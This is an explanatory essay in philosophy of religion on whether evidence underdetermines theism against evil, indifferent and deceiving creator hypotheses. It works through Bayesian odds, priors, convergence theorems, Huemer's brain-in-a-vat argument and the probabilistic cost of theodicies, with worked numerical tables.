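# The underdetermination of theism by evidence: good, evil, indifferent and deceiving creators

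## What does it mean to say that the evidence underdetermines theism?

Philosophers of religion mostly use "theism" to mean the hypothesis that a perfectly good, all-powerful and all-knowing person created the universe. Its defenders cite the order of nature, the existence of conscious minds and many people's religious experiences as evidence for it, and its critics cite suffering as evidence against it. Both sides usually compare theism with the view that there is no creator, but the universe might instead have a creator that is evil, is indifferent to its creatures or deceives them.

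"Underdetermination" is a term from the philosophy of science for cases where a body of evidence does not favour one hypothesis over an incompatible rival. The suspicion that theism is underdetermined is old. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes imagined an all-powerful deceiver. In the eighteenth, David Hume considered a perfectly good first cause alongside malicious, mixed and indifferent ones in Part XI of the *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*. In 2010, Stephen Law challenged theists to explain why believing in a good creator is any more reasonable than believing in an evil one.

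A woman grows up among people who love her, becomes a good violinist, has two children, and dies at forty-four of an inherited disease after six bad years. A good creator could have made the world she lived in, perhaps because the illness drew out a tenderness in her family that nothing else would have, or because it served some good that no human being has thought of. An evil creator could also have made that world, giving her music and children so that there would be more to take away. An indifferent creator could have set up the laws of nature, which produce both violinists and faulty genes, without caring who got which. A deceiving creator might have wanted her to die convinced that someone good was looking after her. If there is no creator, biology accounts for both the joy and the disease. Nothing in the record of her life contradicts any of these explanations, and we could give similar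 explanations for a thousand other lives.

### Theism and its rivals

In *The intrinsic probability of theism*, Miller (2018) defines theism as the view that an omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly good person exists. Paul Draper, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017), adds that this person is eternal, non-physical and the creator of the world, and calls the hypothesis "omni-theism" to distinguish it from other ideas of God. Actual religions assert much more than this. Denying omni-theism does not require denying that someone made the universe. A person who believes in a creator with no interest in human welfare denies omni-theism, and is to that extent an atheist.

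| Hypothesis | What it asserts | Other names and versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good creator | A perfectly good, all-powerful, all-knowing person created the universe | Theism, omni-theism |
| Evil creator | The creator has the same power and knowledge and is perfectly malevolent | Evil god, demon, maltheism |
| Indifferent creator | The creator has no concern for the welfare of individual creatures | Some forms of deism |
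| Deceiving creator | The creator causes or permits false beliefs, about itself or about nearly everything | Descartes' demon |
| Limited creator | The creator is good but falls short of perfect power, or of some other perfection | Finite god |
| Mixed creator or creators | One creator has both good and bad motives, or a good one and a bad one compete | Manichaeism, for the competing pair |
| No creator | No person made the universe | Source physicalism, among others |

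These are families of hypotheses, and some of them overlap. An evil creator would probably lie, so a deceiving creator may also be an evil one, though a creator might instead mislead its creatures out of kindness. Draper's rival hypothesis, "aesthetic deism", holds that an all-powerful creator cares more about a good story than about the welfare of its characters, a view somewhere between indifference and mixed motives. The hypothesis that there is no creator is the broadest and predicts very little, so Draper often works with a narrower version, source physicalism, which holds that the physical world came first and produced every mind.

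### Consistent, equally expected, equally probable

The claim that the evidence underdetermines theism may mean only that a rival hypothesis is consistent with everything we observe. It may also mean that the evidence is equally probable on both hypotheses, so that observing it gives no reason to move from one towards the other. The most ambitious version is that the two hypotheses are equally probable all things considered. People easily move from the first claim to the second, and from the second to the third, but neither inference is valid.

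Evidence can be consistent with two hypotheses and still favour one far more than the other. Suppose that a coin lands heads twenty times in a row. A fair coin can do this, but only about once in a million sets of twenty tosses, while a coin with two heads does it every time, so the result strongly favours the two-headed coin.

Morriston (2014), in *Skeptical Demonism*, makes a similar case about creators by imagining three visitors to our world. All three know that a supremely powerful and intelligent being made it, that general laws govern it, and that it contains creatures who can feel pleasure and pain, but not how much of each they will find. The first, who also knows that the creator is perfectly malicious, is astonished by sunsets, babies' smiles and Mozart, and concludes that the creator must have some malicious reason for putting up with them. The second, who knows that the creator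 is perfectly benevolent, is astonished by the misery and concludes that the creator must have some benevolent reason for allowing it. The third, who knows nothing about the creator's character, finds the mixture unsurprising and argues that it is much less likely given perfect goodness or perfect malice than given indifference. Some theists reply that nobody can estimate such probabilities. Even so, the case shows that hypotheses can be consistent with the same evidence without making it equally probable, because the first two visitors can consistently keep their hypotheses and are still right to be surprised.

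Hume made the same distinction through the character Philo: "The consistence is not absolutely denied, only the inference." Philo compares the world to a house in which every room is uncomfortable. The architect may be right that moving this door or that window would have made matters worse, but one would still blame the architect.

Philosophers of science have had a version of this argument. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses Larry Laudan's complaint that defenders of underdetermination show only that many responses to the evidence are logically possible, then treat them all as equally reasonable. A follower of W. V. O. Quine, who thought that experience tests our beliefs only as a connected whole, can reply that Laudan's standards of reasonableness are themselves beliefs and open to revision. This reply makes Laudan's complaint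 harder to defend, but it does not show that the surviving hypotheses are equally well supported.

Two hypotheses can make the evidence equally probable without being equally probable themselves, because one may have been more probable to begin with. Suppose a parcel due on Tuesday has not come. The courier may have left it at the wrong house, or a foreign intelligence service may have intercepted it. The doorstep would be empty either way, so the empty doorstep favours neither explanation. Almost everyone will still believe that the courier made a mistake, because couriers misdeliver parcels far more often than spies steal them. Draper sets out an argument against theism that relies on this point. If the evidence about God is ambiguous, it leaves the probability of theism where it started, which the argument takes to be very low, rather than moving it to 50%. A theist who thinks the starting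 probability was high can use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. Two hypotheses can also end up equally probable even though the evidence favoured one of them, if that one started out sufficiently less probable.

Gel (2025), in *Who Knows!*, imagines Smith, who is convinced that an all-powerful, all-knowing person created the universe and wonders whether this person is good or evil. Smith is unsure because all his evidence is compatible with both. His uncertainty is justified by the further assumption that the two hypotheses are equal in every other respect, which Gel grants for the sake of argument but does not believe. Compatibility alone would not justify it, since twenty heads in a row are compatible with a fair coin but should not leave Smith unsure whether the coin is fair.

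### Present evidence and all possible evidence

Underdetermination can be transient or permanent. It is transient when the current evidence doesn't favour either of two hypotheses but later evidence could. For example, a correlation between violent video games and playground aggression fits equally well with the idea that the games cause the aggression and the idea that aggressive children like violent games, but a good experiment could separate the two. Underdetermination is permanent when no evidence could ever decide between the hypotheses. Newton's mechanics yields exactly the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifting at a constant velocity, so if the theory is right, no measurement could ever show which is true. Kopf (2025), in *The problem of unconceived alternatives in science and religion*, applies the transient kind to concepts of God.

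John Hick, in *Eschatological Verification Reconsidered*, describes the world as "religiously ambiguous", because people can experience it either religiously or non-religiously. Hick did not think that the ambiguity had to last. In his parable, reprinted by the student study site Peped as *Extract 4* (2012), two men travel the only road there is. One believes that it leads to the Celestial City, the other that it leads nowhere. Neither has travelled it before, but they will find out who was right when they reach the end.

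An afterlife could provide evidence of this sort. The hypotheses of a good creator and an evil one might explain seventy years of mixed fortune equally well, yet predict very different things about the next million years. Someone who woke after death to lasting happiness, among all the people they had lost, would have a strong reason to set aside the evil creator, while someone who woke to face an all-powerful and openly malicious being would have a strong reason to set aside the good one.

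There are two complications. First, if death is simply the end, nobody will be there to discover it, so evidence from beyond death could support a creator but could never support the traveller who expected nothing. Second, happiness would not prove that the creator is good, because an evil creator might grant ten thousand good years as preparation for something terrible, and a deceiving creator could imitate a good one indefinitely. The choice between a good creator and a plainly evil one may therefore be open only for now, but the choice between a good creator and a perfect imitator would remain open whatever anyone observed, provided that the hypothesis includes the imitation from the start.

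It is hard to be confident that two hypotheses will always make the same observable predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Laudan and Jarrett Leplin that theories which agree on everything observable now may disagree later. New instruments change what people can observe, and the background assumptions people use to draw predictions from a theory also change.

### What a creator hypothesis predicts

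Those background assumptions are themselves a source of underdetermination. If apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and I know that you spent $10 on them, I can rule out six oranges, but not one orange with eight apples or two oranges with six. Philosophers call it contrastive underdetermination when several rival hypotheses fit the same data, as they do here. It is the main issue in comparisons between a good creator and an evil one.

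The French physicist Pierre Duhem noticed a separate difficulty, now called holist underdetermination. A hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is false without showing what. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. The search for an eighth led to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they again kept Newton's theory and postulated a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

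Creator hypotheses depend to an unusual degree on auxiliary assumptions. "A perfectly good person created the universe" implies nothing definite about inherited disease until one adds a claim about what such a person would want and tolerate. Page and Baker-Hytch illustrate this in *Meeting the evil god challenge*. If the evil creator has an overriding desire to inflict maximal pain on every sentient creature at all times, the hypothesis predicts what they call "torture-world". If the good creator has an equally single-minded interest in pleasure, the hypothesis predicts "bliss-world". We plainly live in neither, so observation refutes both enlarged hypotheses. It does not refute the original ones, because a believer in either creator can give up the added aim, and Page and Baker-Hytch see no reason to expect a good creator to have such a single-minded interest in pleasure.

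A critic may fairly worry that a believer could go on giving up aims, or inventing new ones, indefinitely. The example of the two planets suggests asking whether there is any reason to accept a replacement apart from the awkward fact that prompted it. Astronomers could check for Neptune independently by pointing a telescope at the place where it ought to be. Adding assumptions to deal with particular facts also makes a theory less probable as a whole before anyone looks at the evidence, as Miller observes, because the probability that two claims are both true can never exceed the probability of either one alone.

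### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Bayes' theorem gives a way to keep these considerations apart and then combine them. It uses three quantities for a hypothesis H and some evidence E:

- the prior probability, P(H), is how probable H is before one takes E into account;
- the likelihood, P(E|H), is how probable E is if H is true;
- the posterior probability, P(H|E), is how probable H is once one has taken E into account.

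A prior may rest on earlier evidence. If it rests on no evidence at all, only on the content of the hypothesis, philosophers call it an intrinsic probability. The theorem itself is

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E).

The troublesome term is P(E), the probability of the evidence in general. To calculate it one has to average the likelihoods of all the competing hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and nobody has a complete list of ways in which a universe might come about. For a comparison of two hypotheses, however, P(E) drops out. Write the theorem once for H₁ and once for H₂, divide one equation by the other, and P(E) cancels:

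P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)].

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours H₁ over H₂.

Suppose a smoke alarm goes off in a kitchen where burnt toast is fifty times as common as fire, so the prior odds of fire to toast are 1 to 50. The alarm sounds in 95 per cent of fires and for 19 per cent of burnt toast. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.19 = 5, and the posterior odds are 5 × 1/50, or 1 to 10. The alarm is evidence of fire, but burnt toast is still ten times as probable. If a more sensitive alarm also sounded for 95 per cent of burnt toast, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1 to 50.

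The odds of 1 to 10 give fire a probability of one in eleven only if fire and toast are the sole possibilities, and the alarm may have a dying battery. Likewise, if indifference were a hundred times as probable as theism, theism would be very improbable, but indifference need not be probable either, because some third hypothesis may be more probable than both. Draper makes the same point about his own rivals to theism.

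In these terms, two hypotheses that make the evidence equally probable have a likelihood ratio of 1, and two that are equally probable all things considered have posterior odds of 1. Consistency with the evidence hardly constrains these numbers, since a hypothesis can be consistent with the evidence even if it gives that evidence a probability of one in a billion.

How strongly the evidence supports a good creator can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose, for illustration, that the mixture of joy and disease is ten times as probable on an indifferent creator as on a good one. A person who began with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the good creator moves to 10 to 1 and still believes in it, while a person who began at even odds moves to 10 to 1 against. Hume's Philo describes two such people. One has a solid argument for a good creator before seeing the world, is disappointed by what is there,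 and rightly keeps the belief. The other has to base any such belief on how the world appears, and finds no ground for it. Philo thought that humans are in the second position. A theist who disagrees needs an argument for a high prior for a good creator, or for a different likelihood ratio.

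## What can Bayes' theorem do with hypotheses that predict the same observations?

If a good creator and an evil one make everything we observe equally probable, Bayes' theorem leaves the odds between them exactly where they were. Suppose that P(E|H₁) = P(E|H₂), and that neither is zero. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds form of the theorem gives

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × 1 = P(H₁) / P(H₂).

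More observations that both hypotheses predict equally well don't change the hypotheses' relative probability. The likelihood ratio for a series of observations E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ is the product of the ratios for the individual observations, each calculated given the earlier ones. If every ratio is 1, so is their product, however large n is. Someone who starts out thinking H₁ three times as probable as H₂ will still think so after updating on all n observations.

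The likelihood ratio for a whole body of evidence can also be 1 because separate pieces cancel out. If a happy childhood is twice as probable given a good creator as given an evil one, and the reverse is true of a miserable childhood, then learning of one of each gives a ratio of 2 × ½ = 1. Learning of another happy childhood would raise the ratio to 2. But if the rival were a perfect imitator of a good creator, no further evidence could change the ratio, because both hypotheses would make every observation equally probable.

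Hypotheses can differ greatly in content and still make the evidence equally probable. The physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, imagine a universe that passes through many cycles, each entirely red or entirely blue. On one theory every cycle is red, and on the other only some are. If nearly every cycle contains observers, both theories make it almost certain that somebody sees red. Hartle and Srednicki hold that when we see red, our evidence is only that somebody does, so two theories that each began with a probability of 1/2 stay there. If observers are so rare that most such universes would contain none, seeing red favours the all-red theory, raising its probability from 1/2 to about 0.91 if the other theory makes a tenth of the cycles red. Some cosmologists would instead treat us as a random pick from all observers, which would favour the all-red theory in both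 cases, so people who agree about what they saw can still disagree about whether two theories predicted it equally well.

### Rising together

Evidence that doesn't distinguish between two hypotheses may still count heavily against a third. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by P(E|H)/P(E), so two hypotheses with the same likelihood get the same multiplier. If their likelihood is higher than P(E), the average likelihood over all the hypotheses, both become more probable.

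Many physicists hold that life would be impossible if certain physical constants were slightly different, a claim philosophers call fine-tuning. Suppose, for illustration, that a life-permitting universe has a probability of 0.5 given a creator, whatever its character, and 0.01 given no creator. Suppose also that someone starts out fairly sceptical that there is a creator and considers each kind equally likely.

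| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good creator | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.32 |
| Evil creator | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.32 |
| Indifferent creator | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.32 |
| No creator | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.157 | 1.00 |

The fourth column sums to P(E), and dividing each entry by that sum gives the posterior. The evidence more than triples the probability of a good creator, and moves the odds of a good creator against no creator from 1 to 7 to about 7 to 1. Yet the odds between the good creator and the evil one are still 1 to 1. A person who accepted these figures should be about 96 per cent confident that the universe has a creator, but should think it twice as likely that this creator is not good as that it is.

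A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would lower the probability of no creator from 0.04 to below 0.001 and raise each of the others to 0.333. Further evidence of this kind could not raise any of them above one third, because it would only divide what is left of the 0.04 among them.

With different priors, the same evidence can make theism more probable than not. If the prior probability is 0.20 for a good creator, 0.05 each for an evil and an indifferent creator, and 0.70 as before for no creator, the good creator's probability rises to 0.64 and each rival's to 0.16. Fine-tuning removes most of the probability that there is no creator, but the good creator is four times as probable as the evil one only because it was four times as probable to begin with.

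### The limit of one half

Suppose that n hypotheses are equally probable and that no two of them can be true together. The probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. This sum cannot exceed 1, so each hypothesis has a probability of at most 1/n. Theism therefore cannot be more probable than not if it has even one such rival, and with three its probability is at most 1/4.

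In that case, theism could have a probability of at most 1/2, and only if no third hypothesis had any probability at all. As Miller points out, finding a hypothesis symmetrical with theism does not fix the probability of either, because the pair leaves other possibilities open. Theism and its denial do cover every possibility, but that does not give each a probability of 1/2. Poston (2020), in *The intrinsic probability of grand explanatory theories*, uses a die to explain why. Either the side with one pip will land up or it will not, but giving each of these a probability of 1/2 would leave the other five sides to share a half between them. The denial of theism similarly covers many hypotheses, and the rules of probability do not require their combined probability to equal that of theism.

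A small advantage over the rival raises the limit on theism's probability only slightly. If theism has probability p and is k times as probable as some rival, then p + p/k ≤ 1, so p ≤ k/(k + 1). This limit is 0.6 when k is 1.5 and about 0.91 when k is 10. Several weaker rivals can lower the limit as much as one strong one. If someone thinks a good creator is twice as probable as each of an evil creator, an indifferent creator and no creator, then p + 3p/2 ≤ 1. So p is at most 0.4, and theism is probably false even though it is the most probable hypothesis on the list. Any unlisted hypotheses with nonzero probability would lower the limit further.

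These limits apply to probabilities both before and after the evidence. A theist who accepts them and still thinks theism is more probable than not must hold that each rival is less probable than theism, all things considered.

### When people with different priors come to agree

Bayesians have long answered the complaint that everything depends on one's priors by saying that people with different priors will agree once they have seen enough evidence. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces the idea back at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937 and credits David Blackwell and Lester Dubins with what appears to be the first general theorem, in 1962. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) presents such theorems as an answer to the charge that priors are arbitrary, because agreement between people is arguably the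 best available proxy for objectivity. The theorems guarantee agreement only under well-defined conditions.

James Hawthorne's *Inductive Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simple case in which evidence outweighs the priors. A coin is either fair or warped so that it lands heads three times in four. It lands heads 72 times in a hundred tosses, which is about 18,000 times as probable if the coin is warped. Someone who began by thinking a fair coin a hundred times as probable as a warped one should now think the warped coin nearly 180 times as probable. Someone who began with no preference should be even more confident that the coin is warped.

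Hawthorne's convergence theorem generalises the case. Suppose that H₁ is true and that people keep making observations for which H₂ gives different probabilities. Under fairly weak conditions, the likelihood ratio of H₂ to H₁ will very probably fall towards zero as the observations accumulate, and the posterior probability of H₂ will fall with it, unless its prior was 1. The speed depends on how much information an observation can be expected to give if H₁ is true, which is

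Σ P(o|H₁) × log₂[P(o|H₁) / P(o|H₂)],

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o. For the warped coin against the fair one this comes to about 0.19 bits a toss, or 19 bits in a hundred tosses, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of around half a million to one. (The 72 heads gave less because they fell short of the 75 one would expect.) The quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when both hypotheses give every outcome the same probability.

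A fair coin might obey ordinary mechanics, or an invisible demon might steer it, choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability. Each outcome has a probability of 1/2 either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and a toss carries no information about which coin it is. Someone who began at a thousand to one in favour of mechanics will still be at a thousand to one after a billion tosses. The same is true of a good creator and a creator that perfectly imitates one, and of any other two hypotheses that give every possible observation the same probability. The theorem does not apply to them, because its central condition is that some observation can distinguish the hypotheses.

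Blackwell and Dubins's theorem may look more promising because it assumes little. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states it for two people whose probabilities are "absolutely continuous" with respect to one another, meaning that any event with zero probability for one also has zero probability for the other. As both keep updating on the same observations, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks towards zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) interprets this as showing that repeated use of Bayes' rule brings people with initially compatible opinions into agreement.

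The agreement, however, is about what they will observe. If Ruth is 99 per cent sure that the creator is good, and Omar is 99 per cent sure that it is an exact imitation of a good one, they will make the same forecasts about tomorrow's weather, next year's epidemics and whatever happens after death. Their forecasts agreed from the start, so nothing they observe will reduce their disagreement about the creator.

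Most people who consider an evil creator do not imagine one that perfectly imitates a good creator. If they expect it to produce more misery than a good creator would, some observations could distinguish the two hypotheses, and the evidence might in principle bring people's views closer together. But this convergence also requires them to agree roughly on the likelihoods. Hawthorne imagines two scientists who understand a pair of theories so differently that the first thinks an event highly likely on one theory and very unlikely on the other, while the second thinks the reverse. The event then supports opposite theories for the two of them. Hawthorne says that if this happened often, it would make a shambles of a science's claim to empirical objectivity. Theists and atheists sometimes disagree almost as badly about what a good creator would permit. If they disagree about whether a good creator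 would permit any inherited disease, more cases of it will not settle the matter.

We may also have too little evidence of the right kind. Hartle and Srednicki say that the exact choice of priors hardly matters when people can run any number of identical trials, but can strongly influence conclusions in cosmology, where data are hard to get. We have only one universe to examine. The billions of lives in it are not independent tests of its creator's character, because once we know roughly how much joy and misery the world contains, one more happy childhood is about equally probable on all the surviving hypotheses.

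### Reasonable priors and arbitrary ones

Philosophers disagree about what follows when only the priors can separate two hypotheses. Some think it is legitimate to use priors here, and that science depends on them as much as theology does. Michael Huemer, in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, compares the hypothesis that you are a normal person living in the early twenty-first century with the hypothesis that you are a brain in a vat, whose experiences scientists are simulating perfectly. Both predict the same experiences, yet almost everyone would think it irrational to believe you are a brain in a vat. As with the spies and the missing parcel, the reason must lie in the priors.

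The same problem arises in ordinary science. Chemists believe that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen partly because electric current splits it into those gases. Huemer points out that they would observe the same thing if water were a compound of sodium and uranium, and these elements turned into hydrogen and oxygen whenever anyone ran the current. Hawthorne adds that for any body of evidence one can invent a hypothesis that entails all of it. Such a hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, so a Bayesian who finds it absurd can express that judgment only by giving it a low prior. Hawthorne thinks that such priors need not be arbitrary, because scientists argue for them, as they do when they compare interpretations of quantum theory. Wesley Salmon takes a similar view in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990). The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had found that scientists choose theories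 partly on considerations beyond observation and prediction, and Salmon counts these as a crucial part of scientific rationality.

Other Bayesians, called subjective Bayesians, hold that any set of priors is permissible provided that it obeys the rules of probability. Huemer shows how much this allows. Write p for the prior of a hypothesis and L for its likelihood divided by the likelihood of the evidence if it is false. The posterior is then

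pL / (pL + 1 − p).

For any fixed L above zero, a suitable prior p can give any posterior strictly between 0 and 1. In the fine-tuning example, L is 50 for the hypothesis that some creator exists. A person with a prior of 0.15 ends up with a posterior of about 0.90, and a person with a prior of 0.0002 ends up with about 0.01. When L is 1, the posterior equals the prior.

Huemer doesn't think the convergence theorems remove this difficulty. They guarantee that two people with given priors would nearly agree if they collected enough evidence. But people have to judge by the evidence they already have, and for any fixed body of evidence, some permissible priors leave two people as far apart as one likes. Huemer concludes that subjective Bayesianism is a form of scepticism, and that some priors must be justified independently of observation. Those who agree with him still have to find out which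 ones. If no priors are justified in this way, it is hard to see what would be wrong with believing in the vat, or with starting from a very high prior for an evil creator.

The brain in the vat is a good argument for using priors, but it doesn't justify anyone's prior for a good creator. Almost everyone finds the vat hypothesis absurd, whereas thoughtful people who have heard the same arguments still disagree about whether a good creator was initially more probable than an evil one. Hartle and Srednicki say that no choice of priors is wrong in principle, but that choosing them to favour a prediction we happen to like expresses only a personal preference. This warning applies to both sides. They regard equal priors for competing theories as standard practice for people who are ignorant. If n hypotheses, including theism, have equal priors and equal likelihoods, theism's probability is 1/n,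 so the result depends heavily on how many rivals one chooses to list.

A person could also refuse to use priors at all. *Statistics, Foundations of* describes what Ian Hacking named the law of likelihood. Under this law, evidence supports one hypothesis over another if and only if the evidence is more probable given the first than given the second. A doctor can use the law to judge whether a test result is evidence of a disease, but not to decide how strongly to believe that the patient has it or whether to treat them. Someone who uses only this law can say that nothing we observe supports a good creator over a perfect imitator. They avoid arbitrary priors, but they also cannot say that the vat is improbable.

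Suppose, then, that reason does require some priors rather than others. Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, grants this and asks how much it helps against hypotheses like the vat. One argument for giving the simplest theory the highest prior is that there is always a simplest theory but never a most complicated one, since any theory can be made more complicated. The probabilities of infinitely many exclusive theories cannot add up to more than 1, so they must eventually shrink, and the least arbitrary arrangement gives the simplest theory the most. Bradley applies this to an endless series of worlds. The first contains no simulations, the second contains one, the third contains a simulation inside a simulation, and so on. On this argument, the world without simulations is the most probable, but it may be only slightly more probable than the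 next, and less probable than all the others together. For example, if each world were nine tenths as probable as the one before, the first would have a probability of 0.10 and the rest would share 0.90.

The same applies to an argument that a good creator is simpler or less arbitrary than an evil one. It would make the good creator more probable, but a theist also needs to know by how much. If the good creator were 1.1 times as probable as the evil one, and both predicted the evidence equally well, theism could have a probability of at most 0.52, even if every other hypothesis about the universe were certainly false.

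## Does a hypothesis that could fit any world gain from fitting this one?

An evil creator that perfectly imitates a good one predicts everything that a good creator does, but only because the imitation is part of the hypothesis. If we knew only that the creator was evil, we would have much less idea what to expect. The brain-in-a-vat hypothesis is similar. Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, distinguishes a broad version of it from a narrow one. On the broad version, scientists with a computer are stimulating a brain so that it has some experiences or other. The narrow version adds that they are giving it the experiences of a normal person. Huemer argues that the broad version makes our actual experiences very improbable, and that the narrow version is very improbable before we take our experiences into account.

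The scientists' computer could produce any sequence of experiences, and almost all possible sequences are meaningless. Huemer had a computer fill a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with random colours, drawn from about 16.7 million. He generated 200 images, and every one looked like static. One possible arrangement of the pixels is a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, but Huemer is sure that you could watch the program for the rest of your life and see only noise. If a brain in a vat were equally likely to have any sequence of experiences, its chance of having coherent ones would be almost zero.

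A sceptic can reply that scientists wouldn't choose experiences at random. Huemer agrees that it is better to consider what the scientists might want and be able to do, but doesn't think this rescues the hypothesis. They might want to give the brain pleasure, make it laugh, improve its character, create a work of art, or produce the sensation of purple. Few possible purposes would lead them to simulate a bland, ordinary life in the early twenty-first century. Even scientists with that purpose would need nearly perfect equipment and programming skills, or the brain would notice delays and bugs.

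The hypothesis that we perceive a real world doesn't predict our experiences in detail either, since a creature with reliable perception could have been an octopus. Huemer therefore compares the two hypotheses on broad features of experience, such as coherence and freedom from glitches, and ignores details like the colour of a tablecloth. If we reliably perceive a world of lasting objects that obey laws, we should expect coherent experience. The vat hypothesis also needs lasting objects and laws, since it needs a vat, but the brain doesn't perceive them, so they give no reason to expect its experiences to be coherent.

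Huemer applies the same argument to God. Kepler's laws describe the planets' motion, including their elliptical orbits, and Newton derived these laws from gravity and his laws of motion. Suppose a philosopher had objected that God might be moving the planets directly and have chosen paths that satisfy Kepler's laws. This fits every observation, but God could also have moved the planets in squares, or in ellipses until New Year's Day and in some other way afterwards. Motions that satisfy Kepler's laws are a minute fraction of those God could have chosen, so the hypothesis gives them a minute probability.

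The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to all the mutually exclusive things we might observe must add up to 1, so if it fits a million of them equally well, it can give each a probability of at most one in a million. Copernicus's theory fit far fewer possible observations. If the Earth and Mars circle the sun at different speeds, Mars should sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky, and astronomers would have had reason to reject the theory if it never did. The theory therefore gained support from the fact that Mars does sometimes appear to move backwards.

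### The cost of a stipulation

It is easy to give the vat hypothesis a likelihood of 1. One only has to add that the scientists are producing exactly the experiences we have. Call the original hypothesis H and the addition A. The probability that both are true is

P(H and A) = P(H) × P(A|H).

If A is the claim that the brain has coherent experiences, then P(A|H) is the same low probability that was the problem in the first place. Adding A to H moves it from the likelihood to the prior.

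Suppose an evil creator has a prior probability of 0.1. Suppose also that such a creator might follow any of 100 equally plausible policies, from constant torture to centuries of happiness followed by betrayal, and that exactly one of them would produce our world.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evil creator, policy unspecified | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
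| Evil creator with the policy that yields our world | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |

The odds between two hypotheses after the evidence depend only on their products in the last column. A rival with a product of 0.01 would be ten times as probable as any version of the evil creator hypothesis.

An addition can also lower the prior by a larger ratio than it raises the likelihood. If three of the 100 policies would produce our world, the broad hypothesis has a likelihood of 0.03 and a product of 0.003. Stipulating one of those three policies raises the likelihood to 1, but the prior is still 0.001, so the product is only 0.001. In *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, Huemer states that such an addition always cuts the prior by at least the ratio by which it raises the likelihood. This is because, if the hypothesis H and the addition A together entail the evidence E, then A cannot be more probable than E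 given H.

*Clarifying the Case for Cosmic Design* (Collins, 2008) gives a good example of what goes wrong when people look only at likelihoods. If someone rolls a fair die twenty times, the chance of getting that exact sequence is about one in 3.6 million billion. The sequence would be unsurprising if there were a demon whose favourite number consisted of those twenty digits and who strongly wanted them to come up, yet nobody would count the rolls as evidence for the demon. Collins, who defends theism, concludes that we should compare likelihoods only for hypotheses that are not ad hoc, and that a hypothesis is not ad hoc if people have some motivation for it apart from the evidence in question.

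The identity above leads to the same conclusion without a special rule. If a demon was equally likely to favour any sequence, the probability that it favours this one is also one in 3.6 million billion, which exactly cancels the gain in likelihood. In Collins's second version of the story, occultists had written down the demon's favourite number in front of reliable witnesses, days before anyone rolled the die. In this version, the rolls are evidence for the demon. The occultists' record gives us a reason, independent of the rolls, to think that if there is a demon it favours this number, so P(A|H) is no longer tiny.

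### How much a theodicy helps

A theodicy adds claims to theism, so the same arithmetic applies. Perrine and Wykstra, in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, discuss an objection that Draper attributes to Richard Otte. Most theists are Christians, Jews or Muslims, whose doctrines go well beyond theism. If those doctrines already entail that the world contains the suffering we see, it may seem that suffering cannot count against their beliefs.

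Perrine and Wykstra answer with a story about Wykstra himself. While on sabbatical at Notre Dame, he sometimes attends a mid-week Mass, and a graduate student guesses that he is a Roman Catholic. The student then learns that he teaches at Calvin College and takes communion every Sunday at a Christian Reformed church. To save the guess, the student supposes that the Vatican has sent Wykstra on a secret mission to divide the Christian Reformed Church. This new hypothesis fits all the evidence, but hardly any Catholics are on secret missions, so it is far less probable than the original guess was before the student learned about Calvin.

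Draper uses a weighted average to work out how much such an addition can help. Let T be theism, E the suffering we observe, and D a doctrine that might help to explain it, such as life after death. Then

P(E|T) = P(D|T) × P(E|T and D) + P(not-D|T) × P(E|T and not-D).

Suppose that life after death has a probability of 0.2 if theism is true, and that our suffering has a probability of 0.8 given theism with life after death and 0.05 given theism without it. Then the probability of our suffering given theism, P(E|T), is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20. Including the possibility of life after death raises this probability from 0.05 to 0.20, but a theist who quoted 0.8 would overstate it fourfold.

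The relevant probability is P(D|T), how probable the doctrine is if there is a good creator. An atheist may think life after death very improbable and still agree that a good creator would probably provide it. But showing that a doctrine is possible isn't enough. If P(D|T) were 0.001 in this example, P(E|T) would rise only from 0.05 to about 0.051.

Now suppose that theism and a single rival each start with a probability of 0.5, and that the suffering has a probability of 0.6 if the rival is true.

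| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theism with life after death | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Theism without life after death | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rival | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.40 | 1.00 |

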